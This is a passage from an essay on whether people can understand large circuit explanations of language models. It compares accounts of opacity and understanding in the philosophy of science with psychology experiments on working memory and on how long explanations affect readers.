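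Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a related point. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, and we would have no idea how to find the water's turbulence or temperature in it.

An attribution graph would help Susan with her first problem, because its edges show how much each feature contributed to the next. It would help less with her second, because the edge weights hold for one prompt with the attention patterns fixed, and a small change to the prompt could alter both the weights and the patterns.

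Beisbart therefore proposes a wider definition. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who had just set it up and used it for the first time would find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. To explain what he means by understanding, he borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. The two most demanding are working out how the outcome would change if the explanation were slightly different, and what would have to be different to produce another outcome.

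His example is the climate model HadCM3, which predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists who know the model's equations and starting conditions can know why it gave that number. But they can't easily infer how the number would change under a different treatment of clouds, or which changes would bring it down to 0.32 metres.

The indirect object identification circuit supports the first ability fairly well, since Wang and colleagues used it to predict that the model would have trouble with sentences in which both names repeat. It supports the second poorly, because a researcher who knew all 26 heads still couldn't say which parts were responsible when the model picked the wrong name in an ordinary sentence.

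An attribution graph also supports inferences of the first kind when the method works, as in the swap of Texas features for California ones. But each new prompt requires a new graph. By Beisbart's standard, then, both explanations leave the model's behaviour partly opaque, and the number of edges is only one reason.

Beisbart considers the objection that simulations are not opaque because researchers can make any inference they like by changing a simulation and running it again. He replies that the extra runs take too long. Simulating a month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours on one type of processor, but GPT-2 small completes a sentence in under a second, so his reply is much weaker for language models. He leaves open whether the one who understands is the scientist alone or the scientist together with her computer. Being easy to rerun would by itself make a network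 less opaque only if the computer is included.

### Opacity that a better reader would not remove

The time it would take to read a large circuit suggests that opacity comes from people's short lives and limited memories. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from a person's limitations and would remain even if those limitations were reduced.

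A reader with a perfect memory and unlimited time could follow an attribution graph of any length, but the graph would still leave its error nodes and attention patterns unexplained. She could also memorise all 26 heads in the indirect object identification circuit and still not know what the neurons contribute.

A better method might fill these gaps in the explanations, so they don't make the network's computation essentially opaque to anyone. But they show that a circuit explanation can be opaque for reasons unrelated to its size.

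Some of these cases fit a distinction that Greif reports from the philosopher Florian Boge. A model can be opaque in how it operates or in what it represents, and either can occur without the other. For example, a researcher might know exactly which inputs raise a feature's activation and which tokens the feature promotes, yet have no idea what it represents. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) considers five common properties of deep networks and traces each of two kinds of opacity to just one of them.

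### Less opaque, or opaque somewhere else?

San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees. A process can become less opaque to a person over time, be more opaque to her than to someone else, or be more opaque to her than another process is. On this view, an essentially opaque process has a minimum opacity that she can approach but not get below. Degrees of opacity suit circuits much better than a yes-or-no property does. Tracing 26 heads made GPT-2 small less opaque, even though nobody knows all the relevant elements.

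His main example is a swinging pendulum. If $\theta$ is its angle from the vertical, $L$ its length and $g$ the strength of gravity, the pendulum obeys

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0.$$

San Pedro treats this equation as one that needs a computer simulation. For small swings, however, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$. If a physicist replaces one with the other, she can solve the equation on paper:

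$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cos\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{g}{L}}\; t\right),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the angle from which the pendulum starts. San Pedro counts this process as fully transparent, so expert knowledge has removed the opacity by restricting the problem to small swings.

Wang and colleagues' three steps are a similar simplification. They work for ordinary sentences with one repeated name and fail for others. But a physicist can calculate in advance how the error in her approximation grows. Replacing $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ gives an error of about 0.5% at 10 degrees and 57% at 90 degrees. There is no formula for the error in the three steps, so researchers have to find where the steps fail by trying other sentences.

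San Pedro also considers whether expert knowledge only moves the opacity elsewhere. The simplified problem is easy to follow, but the expertise behind the simplification may itself be opaque. Attribution graphs are a clear case. The features that make them readable come from a transcoder, which is another trained network, and the supernodes depend on a researcher's judgement. A reader of the final diagram has far fewer elements to know, partly because she relies on choices it doesn't show.

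### Blaming the design

In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Julian Newman argues that simulations are opaque because their developers failed to follow good software engineering practice, not because of human limitations. Durán and Formanek quote his claim that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", since its modular structure lets people find and correct errors.

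If this is right about ordinary software, trained networks may be opaque because nobody designed them in modules. Gao and colleagues' sparse models give this idea some support, since their circuits were much smaller than those in ordinary networks of comparable quality. The human readers were the same in both cases, so the difference in size must come from the networks.

Durán and Formanek reply to Newman that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers hide the details of one part of a program from people working on another. Hiding details is useful when a module's description covers everything the rest of the program depends on, which programmers can arrange for their own software. But in GPT-2 small, no description of the backup heads is complete without the name movers. The 26 heads therefore do not meet Humphreys' standard of transparency, which requires the steps to be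 acceptable in combination as well as individually.

### Which kind of transparency a circuit provides

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how code carries out the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when that code ran on particular hardware and data. Creel recommends aiming for whichever form is most useful for the task.

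A language model can be transparent in one way and opaque in another. Programmers wrote the code that multiplies the weights and can read it. They can also record every activation during a run. What they lack is knowledge of the algorithm that the weights carry out. (It is debatable whether the weights count as code. If they do, most of the structure is unknown too.)

The indirect object identification circuit is meant to provide functional transparency. Its three steps and seven classes of heads describe an algorithm for a whole family of sentences, though only for those the model gets right. A reader could forget most of the 26 heads and still know the outline of the algorithm, so memorising them all matters less than Humphreys' definitions suggest.

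An attribution graph is closer to run transparency, because it describes what happened on one prompt. This may be the most useful form for an engineer investigating a single bad answer, since she can look up the few edges she needs. Reading more graphs may not be enough for someone who wants to know how the model works in general. A reader could know every edge in the graphs for all twelve "during" prompts from Ameisen and colleagues and still not know a general rule for when the model produces "during".

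## Does understanding require holding the whole explanation in mind?

A person can know every element of a circuit without understanding the behaviour, so Humphreys' definitions can't settle how much of an explanation she must hold in mind at once. Philosophers who write about understanding disagree on this. Some also hold that something can be an explanation even if nobody ever understands it.

### Can something explain if nobody grasps it?

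In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) uses an example from neuroscience to separate four uses of the word "explain". A lecturer explains the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, to a class. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains the pulse by producing it. A mathematical model by Hodgkin and Huxley also explains it, and we can say, a little awkwardly, that the lecturer's mental picture of the mechanism does too. It would be odd to say that the lecturer and the ions together explain the pulse, and Craver takes this as a sign that the word means something different in each case.

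Craver thinks an explanation is the mechanism itself, and a text is explanatory only if it describes the mechanism correctly. The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished this ontic view from an epistemic one in 1982, and Craver quotes him as saying that explanations exist "whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Michael Strevens, another philosopher who holds the ontic view, compares the study of how people communicate explanations to an astronomer's study of the atmosphere, which matters only because it blurs the stars.

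If the ontic view is right, a circuit of any size can explain a model's output. For example, whatever parts of GPT-2 small produce the output "Mary" explain that output, however many there are. Craver says that many mechanisms are too complex, and too full of obscuring detail, for anyone to communicate them directly.

This does not answer the argument from size, which is about understanding, a topic Craver treats separately. He says the lecturer understands the pulse when he can call up a suitable mental representation of it and, for example, answer questions about how the pulse would change with different ion concentrations. A mechanism could explain the pulse in the ontic sense even if nobody could do this.

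Craver also describes two ways a lecture can fail even when everyone is paying attention. The students may perfectly learn a false explanation, or they may hear a true one and leave confused. Short summaries of circuits risk teaching readers something false, and long lists of edges risk confusing them.

The epistemic view is that an explanation has to make something intelligible to someone. Craver cites William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who hold that explanations contain representations of mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, agrees with Craver that an explanation must depict whatever is responsible for an event, but adds that it must also be able to create understanding in people.

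A correct circuit explanation that nobody has read could still pass Potochnik's test if someone could understand the behaviour by reading it. If the circuit were too large for anyone to understand, she and Craver would agree that nobody understands the behaviour through it, but disagree about whether it explains the behaviour.

### Is a more detailed explanation a better one?

David Lewis used "the whole explanation" to mean the complete truth about an event's causal history. For a single output of "Mary" by GPT-2 small, this would include every multiplication the model performed to produce it and, further back, the model's training and the people who wrote the training text.

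The ontic view doesn't imply that anyone should try to write down an ideally complete explanation. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver denies that more details always make an explanation better. He accepts that an ideally complete one would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details.

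His own standard is that a model should include all the relevant information and nothing else. He and David Kaplan later made this more precise by treating the thing to be explained as a contrast. The question "Why did the model answer 95?" is incomplete until we add "and not 94" or "and not a word". Another detail improves the explanation only if it bears on the contrast. This supports leaving the "boring" features out of an attribution graph when they don't bear on the reader's question.

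An explanation can contain only relevant details and still be long. Zhang and colleagues had to add 63 components to the 26 heads to account for most of GPT-2 small's mistakes. If those components determine whether the model answers "John" or "Mary" in the sentences it gets wrong, all 63 are relevant.

Potochnik goes further and argues that adding true information about causes can make an explanation worse. Vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group. Suppose two biologists ask why the bats share selectively instead of not sharing at all. One wants to know why natural selection favoured sharing. The answer is that a bat that shares today can expect help when it is starving. The other wants to know how the trait spreads through the population, whether by genes or by learning. Potochnik says they are asking the same question with the same contrast, yet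 neither would accept the other's explanation. She also thinks a combined explanation would mislead the first biologist by suggesting that the benefit of sharing depends on how the trait spreads.

A defender of the ontic view could answer that the biologists are asking two different questions. Large graphs still carry a similar risk, because a reader who sees 137 nodes all drawn the same way may assume that they all matter to her question.

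### What philosophers expect from mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine parts of both views. They define the field as the search for explanations that are about the model itself, are ontic (referring to real entities and not just useful fictions), trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false. They also believe that a trained network already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour for researchers to extract, which is close to Craver's view.

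One measure of an explanation's success is explanatory faithfulness, the extent to which the activations $s_i$ that the explanation implies at each layer $i$ match the model's actual activations $x_i$. A circuit that gives the right output through the wrong intermediate activations would fail. The measure doesn't penalize length, so a complete record of the activations would match perfectly. The three-step summary of the indirect object identification circuit can hardly be scored, because it makes no claims about layers.

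Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has, what she finds easy to understand, and what she wants to do, so the most faithful explanation isn't always the best one. Someone who needs a guarantee that a system is safe will want more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The weak version is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. They offer no argument for it, but they think interpretability can't succeed if it is false. The conjecture assumes that people have enough time, good concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. With that much help, 20,000 edges might not be an obstacle. They worry more that a network might use concepts too alien for anyone to learn, which could stop a reader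 from understanding even a small circuit.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want explanations that capture how a whole trained network is organised. They argue that scattered facts about single outputs don't let anyone predict what a system will do in new situations. They answer the objection that large networks are too complex for this by arguing that nobody has to inspect the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, one at a time. Researchers look for patterns, which can recur many times in one network.

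Their main evidence is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1. It has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers who traced it could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Detectors for simple edges feed detectors for lines and slight curves, which combine into detectors for full curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to the same design, and it responded to test images much as the original did. That researcher surely didn't hold all 50,000 numbers in mind. A rule for each family of neurons, applied many times, would have been enough.

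Kästner and Crook admit that much depends on what it means to grasp something. They say that grasping involves using an element of a system to draw inferences, make decisions or carry out further tasks. Someone could meet that standard for each part of a network in turn.

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), also uses the curve circuit as an example but is more cautious about it. He notes that the study covers the first five of InceptionV1's 22 layers and that the whole network has between five and six million parameters. Explaining small parts of a network doesn't guarantee that researchers can explain all of it.

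Rabiza also distinguishes interpretability from comprehensibility. A system is interpretable if someone can study how it turns inputs into outputs. It is comprehensible if words or pictures help people make sense of what it produces. A mechanistic explanation can make a system more interpretable without making it more comprehensible, especially to people with no technical training. He therefore suggests detailed explanations for developers and simpler ones for ordinary users.

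Kathleen Creel thinks that a map of a program's parts is not enough when the parts are "tiny, simple, and numerous", like neurons. Rabiza answers that researchers can use other units, such as circuits and features. This works well for a circuit of 26 attention heads but less well for features, because a transcoder can have 30 million of them, and Creel's doubt applies to those too.

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that every network has a single correct decomposition into units. When researchers extract more features, they often find several narrow ones in place of one broad one. Many see this as a problem because they assume that only one version can be right. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to biology, where scientists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which is the real level. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal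 understanding, prediction and intervention in a particular study. A researcher may therefore choose a coarse decomposition with few parts, but she still has to check whether it is good enough for her purpose.

### What each account of understanding demands

There are at least three ways in which a person could have an explanation available to her:

- **Joint grasp:** she has all the parts in mind together and sees how they bear on one another.
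- **Ready recall:** she can bring any part back from memory when she needs it.
- **Successful consultation:** she can find the parts she needs in a document or a program and reach the right answer.

Philosophers mostly don't state their accounts in these terms, so sorting them takes some interpretation.

The strictest standard comes from machine learning. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which is joint grasp. In his looser version, the person only has to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. She could use paper, but even one attention head would take too long. To compute a single query, a head in GPT-2 small multiplies each of 768 numbers from the residual stream by 64 weights, which makes 49,152 multiplications. At ten seconds each, they would take her about 17 working days. People can follow an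 explanation made of 26 heads only because the labels on the heads leave out this arithmetic. Lipton's standard is for models, though, and someone might understand an explanation of a model even if the model doesn't meet it.

Strevens says that a person understands a phenomenon when she grasps a correct explanation of it. This is nearly the same as premise 1 in the argument from size, and it seems to require joint grasp. Someone who has grasped 26 heads separately has not yet grasped the explanation they form together. But Potochnik reports that Strevens also thinks an explanation should include only details that make a difference to what it explains. The explanation a person has to grasp as a whole may therefore be short.

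The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as many moving molecules can see that squeezing it into a smaller space will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls more often. She has to put these few ideas together herself, and reading the new pressure off a computer is no substitute.

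De Regt's test requires grasping a small core of the explanation all at once. The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found passes easily, because it relies on an average that shrinks as the text gets longer, and anyone can see that this will cause mistakes on long lists. A pruned attribution graph mostly fails, because what happens in it depends on how thousands of positive and negative numbers add up, which nobody can predict without calculating.

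Alison Hills describes understanding why something is true as a kind of cognitive control. Someone who has it can follow an explanation, put it in her own words, infer the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. Reading answers out of a manual would not be enough. Being able to recall the explanation readily is closer to what Hills requires, as long as the person can also reason with it.

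Daniel Wilkenfeld connects understanding with compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe his account, a person understands a set of observations if she has an explanation that is shorter than the observations and lets her reproduce them or predict new ones. She must be able to recall the short version readily and unpack it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression alone isn't enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

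The least demanding standard is the ability to answer what James Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. For Woodward, one thing causes another if changing the first changes the second, provided the change doesn't disturb anything else that could affect the second. Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski measure a person's understanding by how many of these questions she can answer correctly. She could perhaps answer them by consulting the explanation, without holding all of it in mind, although Ylikoski and Kuorikoski also count it in an explanation's favour if people can follow it easily.

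Rabiza thinks mechanistic explanations are well suited to what-if questions, partly because researchers can switch off a component and see what changes. But a researcher who has to run the model to find the answer has learned it from an experiment, not from the explanation.

| Account | What the person must be able to do | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton, strict version | Contemplate the whole model at once | Joint grasp of everything |
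| Lipton, looser version | Work through every calculation in reasonable time | Consultation |
| Strevens | Grasp a correct explanation | Joint grasp of what makes a difference |
| De Regt | See consequences without exact calculation | Joint grasp of a small core |
| Hills | Explain in her own words and reason in both directions | Ready recall |
| Wilkenfeld | Unpack a short description | Ready recall of the short version |
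| Woodward; Ylikoski and Kuorikoski | Answer what-if questions | Possibly only consultation |

### Two readers

Suppose Ana has memorised the three-step summary of the indirect object identification circuit: find the names, drop any name that repeats, and output the one that remains. Ben has a pruned attribution graph with 137 nodes and up to 9,316 edges, made from the prompt about an "International Advanced Security Group". He has studied it for an hour or two and can search it on a screen. The explanations are about different models and tasks, so we can only compare the kinds of question Ana and Ben can answer.

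Ana can say at once what GPT-2 small would write if Mary had given the drink instead of John, and she can do the same for other names. A list of 100 names gives 9,900 ordered pairs for each sentence template, and the model prefers the name she predicts more than 99% of the time. She can also predict that the model will make mistakes when both names repeat, though she would probably expect too many, since it still gets most of those sentences right.

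She does badly on questions about the inside of the model. Suppose someone reverses the signal for where "John" first stood but leaves the signal for which name repeated as it was. Ana's three steps don't mention positions, so if she has to guess, she will probably say that nothing changes. If she looks up the formula that Wang and colleagues found, she can work out the score gap:

$$2.31 \times (-1) + 0.99 \times 1 = -1.32.$$

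The gap is negative, so the model would now prefer "John".

Ben is better at questions about the circuit's internals. If someone asks how much a feature for "Security" contributes directly to a feature that promotes the letter S, he finds the edge between them on his screen and reads its weight. Without the screen, he could say little more than that the features for each word promote its first letter.

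Ben would find it much harder to predict how the output would change without the "Security" feature, because its influence travels along many paths. If those paths pass through three stages of ten nodes each, and every node connects to every node in the next stage, there are 1,000 paths. A computer can add up their effects, but Ben can't do that in a reasonable time by looking at edges. Even the computer's answer would assume that the attention patterns stay the same.

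Ben also can't predict from the graph alone what the model would do with the "International Advanced Defence Group", because some different features would be active on that prompt. He can guess that the acronym will contain a D, but then he is relying on a general rule he worked out himself, and that rule is about as short as Ana's summary.

| What-if question | Ana, with three steps | Ben, with 137 nodes |
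|---|---|---|
| What would the model do with other names, or another organisation? | Unaided | Only by using a rule of his own |
| What if the sentence breaks the usual pattern? | Unaided, but only roughly | Not from this graph |
| How much does one part contribute directly to another? | Only by consulting the research behind the summary | By looking it up |
| What would happen to the output without one of the parts? | Only by consulting the research behind the summary | Only with a computer's help |
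| Why did the model make a particular mistake? | No | Only with another graph |

De Regt and Wilkenfeld would presumably say that Ana understands more, because she sees consequences without calculating and gets thousands of predictions from three lines. If we go by what-if questions alone, we can't easily rank Ana and Ben, because each can answer questions the other can't. An engineer who wants to edit the model would probably prefer Ben's graph.

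### Why looking things up may not be enough

Even if Ben became so quick with the software that he could correctly answer any question about a direct effect, he might still not understand why the model finishes the acronym as it does. A clerk with a good enough manual could answer the same questions about a machine she had never thought about, without seeing how the answers are connected. To see that one fact is part of the reason for another, a person has to think about both together. Susan, the super-scientist in Beisbart's example, had the same problem.

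This argument depends on an intuition about the clerk that someone who defines understanding as an ability may not share. A more practical argument is that people can't consult an explanation well unless they know which parts to look at.

A researcher who wants to know what would happen without the three name movers might look them up, read that they copy the right name to the output, and conclude that the model would fail. To get the answer right, she would also have to look up the backup heads and the negative heads, which make up for most of the loss. She would have no reason to do that from the description of the name movers unless she already had some idea of the whole circuit.

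A cross-reference would solve this particular problem, now that researchers have found the connection. But nobody can write a cross-reference for a connection that hasn't been found, and a person who can think about several parts together seems more likely to notice such connections.

### Why joint grasp of everything is too much to ask

People understand many things that they can't hold in mind all at once, such as a car engine or the causes of a long war. A physicist still understands the tides while she is asleep, so her understanding can't consist in having the explanation in mind. At most, it requires her to be able to bring the explanation to mind when she needs it.

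This suggests a weaker requirement that is still consistent with the argument about the clerk. To understand the answer to a question, a person has to bring together the parts of the explanation that bear on that question. She can leave the rest in memory or on paper until she needs it for another question. The requirement therefore limits the number of parts she needs for any one question, not the total number. The curve circuit has 50,000 parameters, but someone who wants to know how lines become curves has to think about only a few families of neurons.

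If this is right, the argument from size fails for circuits that people can understand one piece at a time. It still holds for questions that involve too many parts at once. Ben's question about the output may be one of these, if the feature's influence is spread over a thousand paths without a few of them dominating.

Rabiza considers the possibility that the parts of large networks generally depend heavily on many other parts, in which case decomposition may explain only small subsystems. Kästner and Crook think that networks can be more or less decomposable, and that researchers will find out how decomposable they are only by trying to decompose them.

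### Understanding in degrees

On most of these accounts, understanding also comes in degrees. One person can answer more what-if questions than another, or have better control over an explanation. If so, it is too strong to conclude that nobody understands a behaviour through a large circuit. Many people understand a good deal about why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary", even if nobody understands it fully.

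This makes the argument from size less worrying, but it doesn't settle how to measure a person's understanding. The share of the explanation she knows is a poor measure. Suppose someone learns about every head in the indirect object identification circuit except the four S-inhibition heads. She knows 22 of the 26 heads, or 85%. She can say that the early heads detect the repeated "John" and that the name movers copy a name, but not why they copy "Mary". Someone who knows only seven heads, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, can give a much better explanation of why they copy "Mary".

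Counting the what-if questions someone can answer is more promising, but someone has to choose which questions to include. Ana can answer nearly all questions about which name the model will choose in ordinary sentences, but almost none about the fewer than 1% of sentences that the model gets wrong.

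## How large an explanation can people use in experiments?

The argument from size assumes a limit on how much a person can grasp at once. Psychologists have tried to measure that limit, and computer scientists have tested whether people do worse when an explanation of a model gets longer. The results depend heavily on the task. People who have to relate several variables to one another fail at about five, but people who look up answers in a list of rules are about as accurate with ten lines as with two.

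### How much fits in mind

Working memory holds information while a person is using it. George Miller suggested in 1956 that it can hold about seven items. Nelson Cowan's later estimate, in *The Magical Mystery Four*, is three to five meaningful items for young adults. An item can be large if the person already knows it as a unit, which psychologists call a chunk. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four items for someone who recognises each group.

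The limit also varies with the material. The same paper reports that people can hold about eight digits, close to six concrete words, and only one or two shaded cubes.

A circuit explanation consists largely of links between components, and links may be harder to hold in mind than components. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people memorise lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. They made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words that weren't on it. They still knew which words they had seen but had begun to mix them up. Someone reading about the indirect object identification circuit could similarly remember that it has name movers and S-inhibition heads but forget which feeds the other.

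### Four variables at a time

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many variables people can relate to one another. Each problem had a set of bar graphs and an incomplete description of the pattern in them, which participants had to complete. The participants were 30 academics used to reading this kind of data.

The patterns were statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. That is a two-way interaction. If flavour changes the preference more when the cakes are iced, the interaction is three-way, and so on. Nobody can solve such a problem by considering one variable at a time. In the main comparisons, Halford and colleagues kept the amount of text and the number of bars about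 the same, so the harder problems were not harder just because there was more to read.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. In a University of Queensland press release (2005), Halford recalled one comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." The participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

This result supports premise 2 of the argument from size. Having the explanation on a screen may not remove this limit, because the participants had the graphs in front of them. But it was one small experiment, and the researchers chose unfamiliar problems so that participants couldn't use shortcuts they already knew.

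The limit also applies only to variables whose effects depend on one another. A reader can consider the direct contributions to a feature in an attribution graph separately, because they add together. But the name movers, backup heads and negative heads in the indirect object identification circuit already form a three-way interaction.

### How experts get around the limit

*Planning Following Stroke* describes two main ways people deal with a task that involves too many variables. They can segment it, working through it in stages, or they can chunk several variables into one. For example, velocity is a relation between distance and time, but a driver can treat it as a single number on a dial. While she does, she loses access to the relation, so she can't work out from the needle's position how her speed would change if the same trip took longer.

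Much of the evidence on chunking comes from chess. In experiments described in *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems*, players saw a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to reproduce it from memory. Masters did far better than weaker players, but just as badly when the pieces were placed randomly. So their advantage came from recognising patterns, not from better memory in general. An expert may know about 10,000 such patterns.

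This kind of expertise can be quite narrow. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports that players do better by about one standard deviation in skill on positions from openings they specialise in, so a grandmaster plays at the level of a master outside her own openings.

Chunks in working memory can't fully explain experts' recall, because distracting experts with another task barely affects it. According to *Functional cerebral reorganization*, psychologists therefore proposed that experts quickly move information into long-term memory, using structures they have built through practice. If so, training can greatly increase how much of a familiar subject a person has available, which weakens premise 2. But *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments in which people tended to recall less as the number of items rose, even when the number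 of chunks stayed the same.

### What would count as a chunk in a circuit

A chunk in a circuit would be a group of components that a reader recognises and can reason about as one thing. Induction heads are a good candidate, because someone who knows how they work can treat all four in the indirect object identification circuit as one item. Wang and colleagues' seven classes of heads still exceed Cowan's limit of three to five items, but their three-step summary fits within it.

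In an attribution graph, the natural candidates are supernodes, which are groups of features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) examined 15 graphs that people had annotated by hand. On average, the annotators grouped 34 features into 6.6 supernodes, or about five features each. Such graphs have about 585 features after pruning at the paper's setting, so the annotators grouped only about 6% of them.

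Patel and colleagues then had a language model group the features. When it worked through the full pruned graph, it grouped about 208 features, six times as many as the human annotators, into only 8.3 supernodes. So a diagram could cover much more of a graph with hardly any more boxes. We don't know whether people could reason with those boxes, because language models judged their quality, mainly by matching descriptions to features and texts. A box with 25 features is also more likely than a smaller one to hide important differences between features.

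A label alone also doesn't make a supernode a chunk. Chess masters have studied their patterns for years, but a reader may be seeing a box labelled "say DAG" for the first time.

### Longer lists of rules

Two experiments by largely the same researchers measured how longer explanations affect readers. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed people a list of rules that supposedly explained how a system recommends food or medicine to an alien. One rule might be that the alien wants fruit or grains when it is windy at the weekend. The experiment used aliens because nobody has prior knowledge of what they eat. Participants saw the rules, some observations and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Half of the time it didn't, so the task tested whether people could spot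 errors.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added two kinds of question. In simulation questions, participants predicted the recommendation themselves. In counterfactual questions, they said whether changing one observation would affect whether the recommendation was right.

Both experiments varied the number of lines, the number of newly defined concepts and the number of times a term was repeated. Each range in the table covers the food and medicine versions.

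| | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 600 | 900 |
| People in the analysis | 452 | 367 |
| Lines in the length experiment | 2, 6 or 10 | 2, 5 or 10 |
| Extra time per line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| Extra time per new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| Extra time per repetition of a term | 2.1 to 2.4 seconds | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not significant |
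| Effect on accuracy | Small, few effects significant | No significant effect |

Longer explanations slowed people down but hardly affected their accuracy, including their accuracy at spotting wrong recommendations. This may be partly because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. In the 2019 experiment, only 41% of the recruits remained in the analysis.

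The type of question mattered much more. In Lage and colleagues' length experiment, the odds of a correct answer were 76% to 82% lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions, going by their regression weights. Counterfactual questions also took about 14 to 21 seconds longer. Many philosophers treat the ability to answer what-if questions as a mark of understanding, so testing people only on predicting outputs could overestimate their understanding.

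These results don't contradict Halford and colleagues, because readers can easily work through a list of rules in parts. They can scan ten lines for the one that applies and ignore the other nine. Even when an answer depended on five new concepts, they could check whether each one applied before moving on to the next. They can't divide a five-way interaction this way, because they have to consider all five variables together.

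To the researchers' surprise, people were 8 to 15 seconds slower when a concept had a name and its own line than when the rules spelled it out wherever it was needed. Narayanan and colleagues compare defining a concept to naming a node in a neural network, so supernodes could slow readers down too. But every question was about a different alien, so participants had no chance to get used to a name. A term like "induction head" probably saves researchers time because they have used it hundreds of times.

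### Two coefficients or eight

A list of rules has no numbers to add up, but an attribution graph does. A closer comparison is the work of Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. The two-fact version was

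$$\text{price} = c + 350{,}000\, b + 1{,}000\, s,$$

where $b$ is the number of bathrooms, $s$ is the area in square feet and $c$ is a constant. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models made the same predictions on almost all of them, so only the presentation differed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, most of whom guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. People who saw two coefficients guessed best, while those who saw all eight did worst, even compared with those who saw none, although the researchers noticed this only in an unplanned analysis. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices showed the same pattern.

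To test whether people notice mistakes, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which made its predicted price far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The number of coefficients had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake, so this result is about the effect of showing a model's workings.

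The problem disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people estimated each price themselves before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms largely removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. An engineer absorbed in a large graph might similarly overlook something strange about the prompt, though nobody has tested this.

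The number eight also appears in research on image classifiers. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate when an explanation had at most eight concepts. That study set an upper limit of 32 concepts, far below the hundreds of nodes in a typical pruned graph.

### No experiments on circuits yet

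A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which people read circuits or attribution graphs, though some may exist. The closest was *PatchLens* by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), who built a tool that lets people without a technical background do activation patching in a web browser. In a study with 61 people, they compared it with a tool that teaches how transformers are built. The comparison of what people learned was inconclusive, but users of the new tool reported less mental effort, and 21 of 32 tried their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. The study did not vary the size of the explanations.

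Labelling features is slow for beginners. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a survey in which 21 people worked out what two features of an image model respond to and predicted how active the features would be on other images. They took 25 minutes on average for the two features. At that rate, 585 features would take more than 120 hours.

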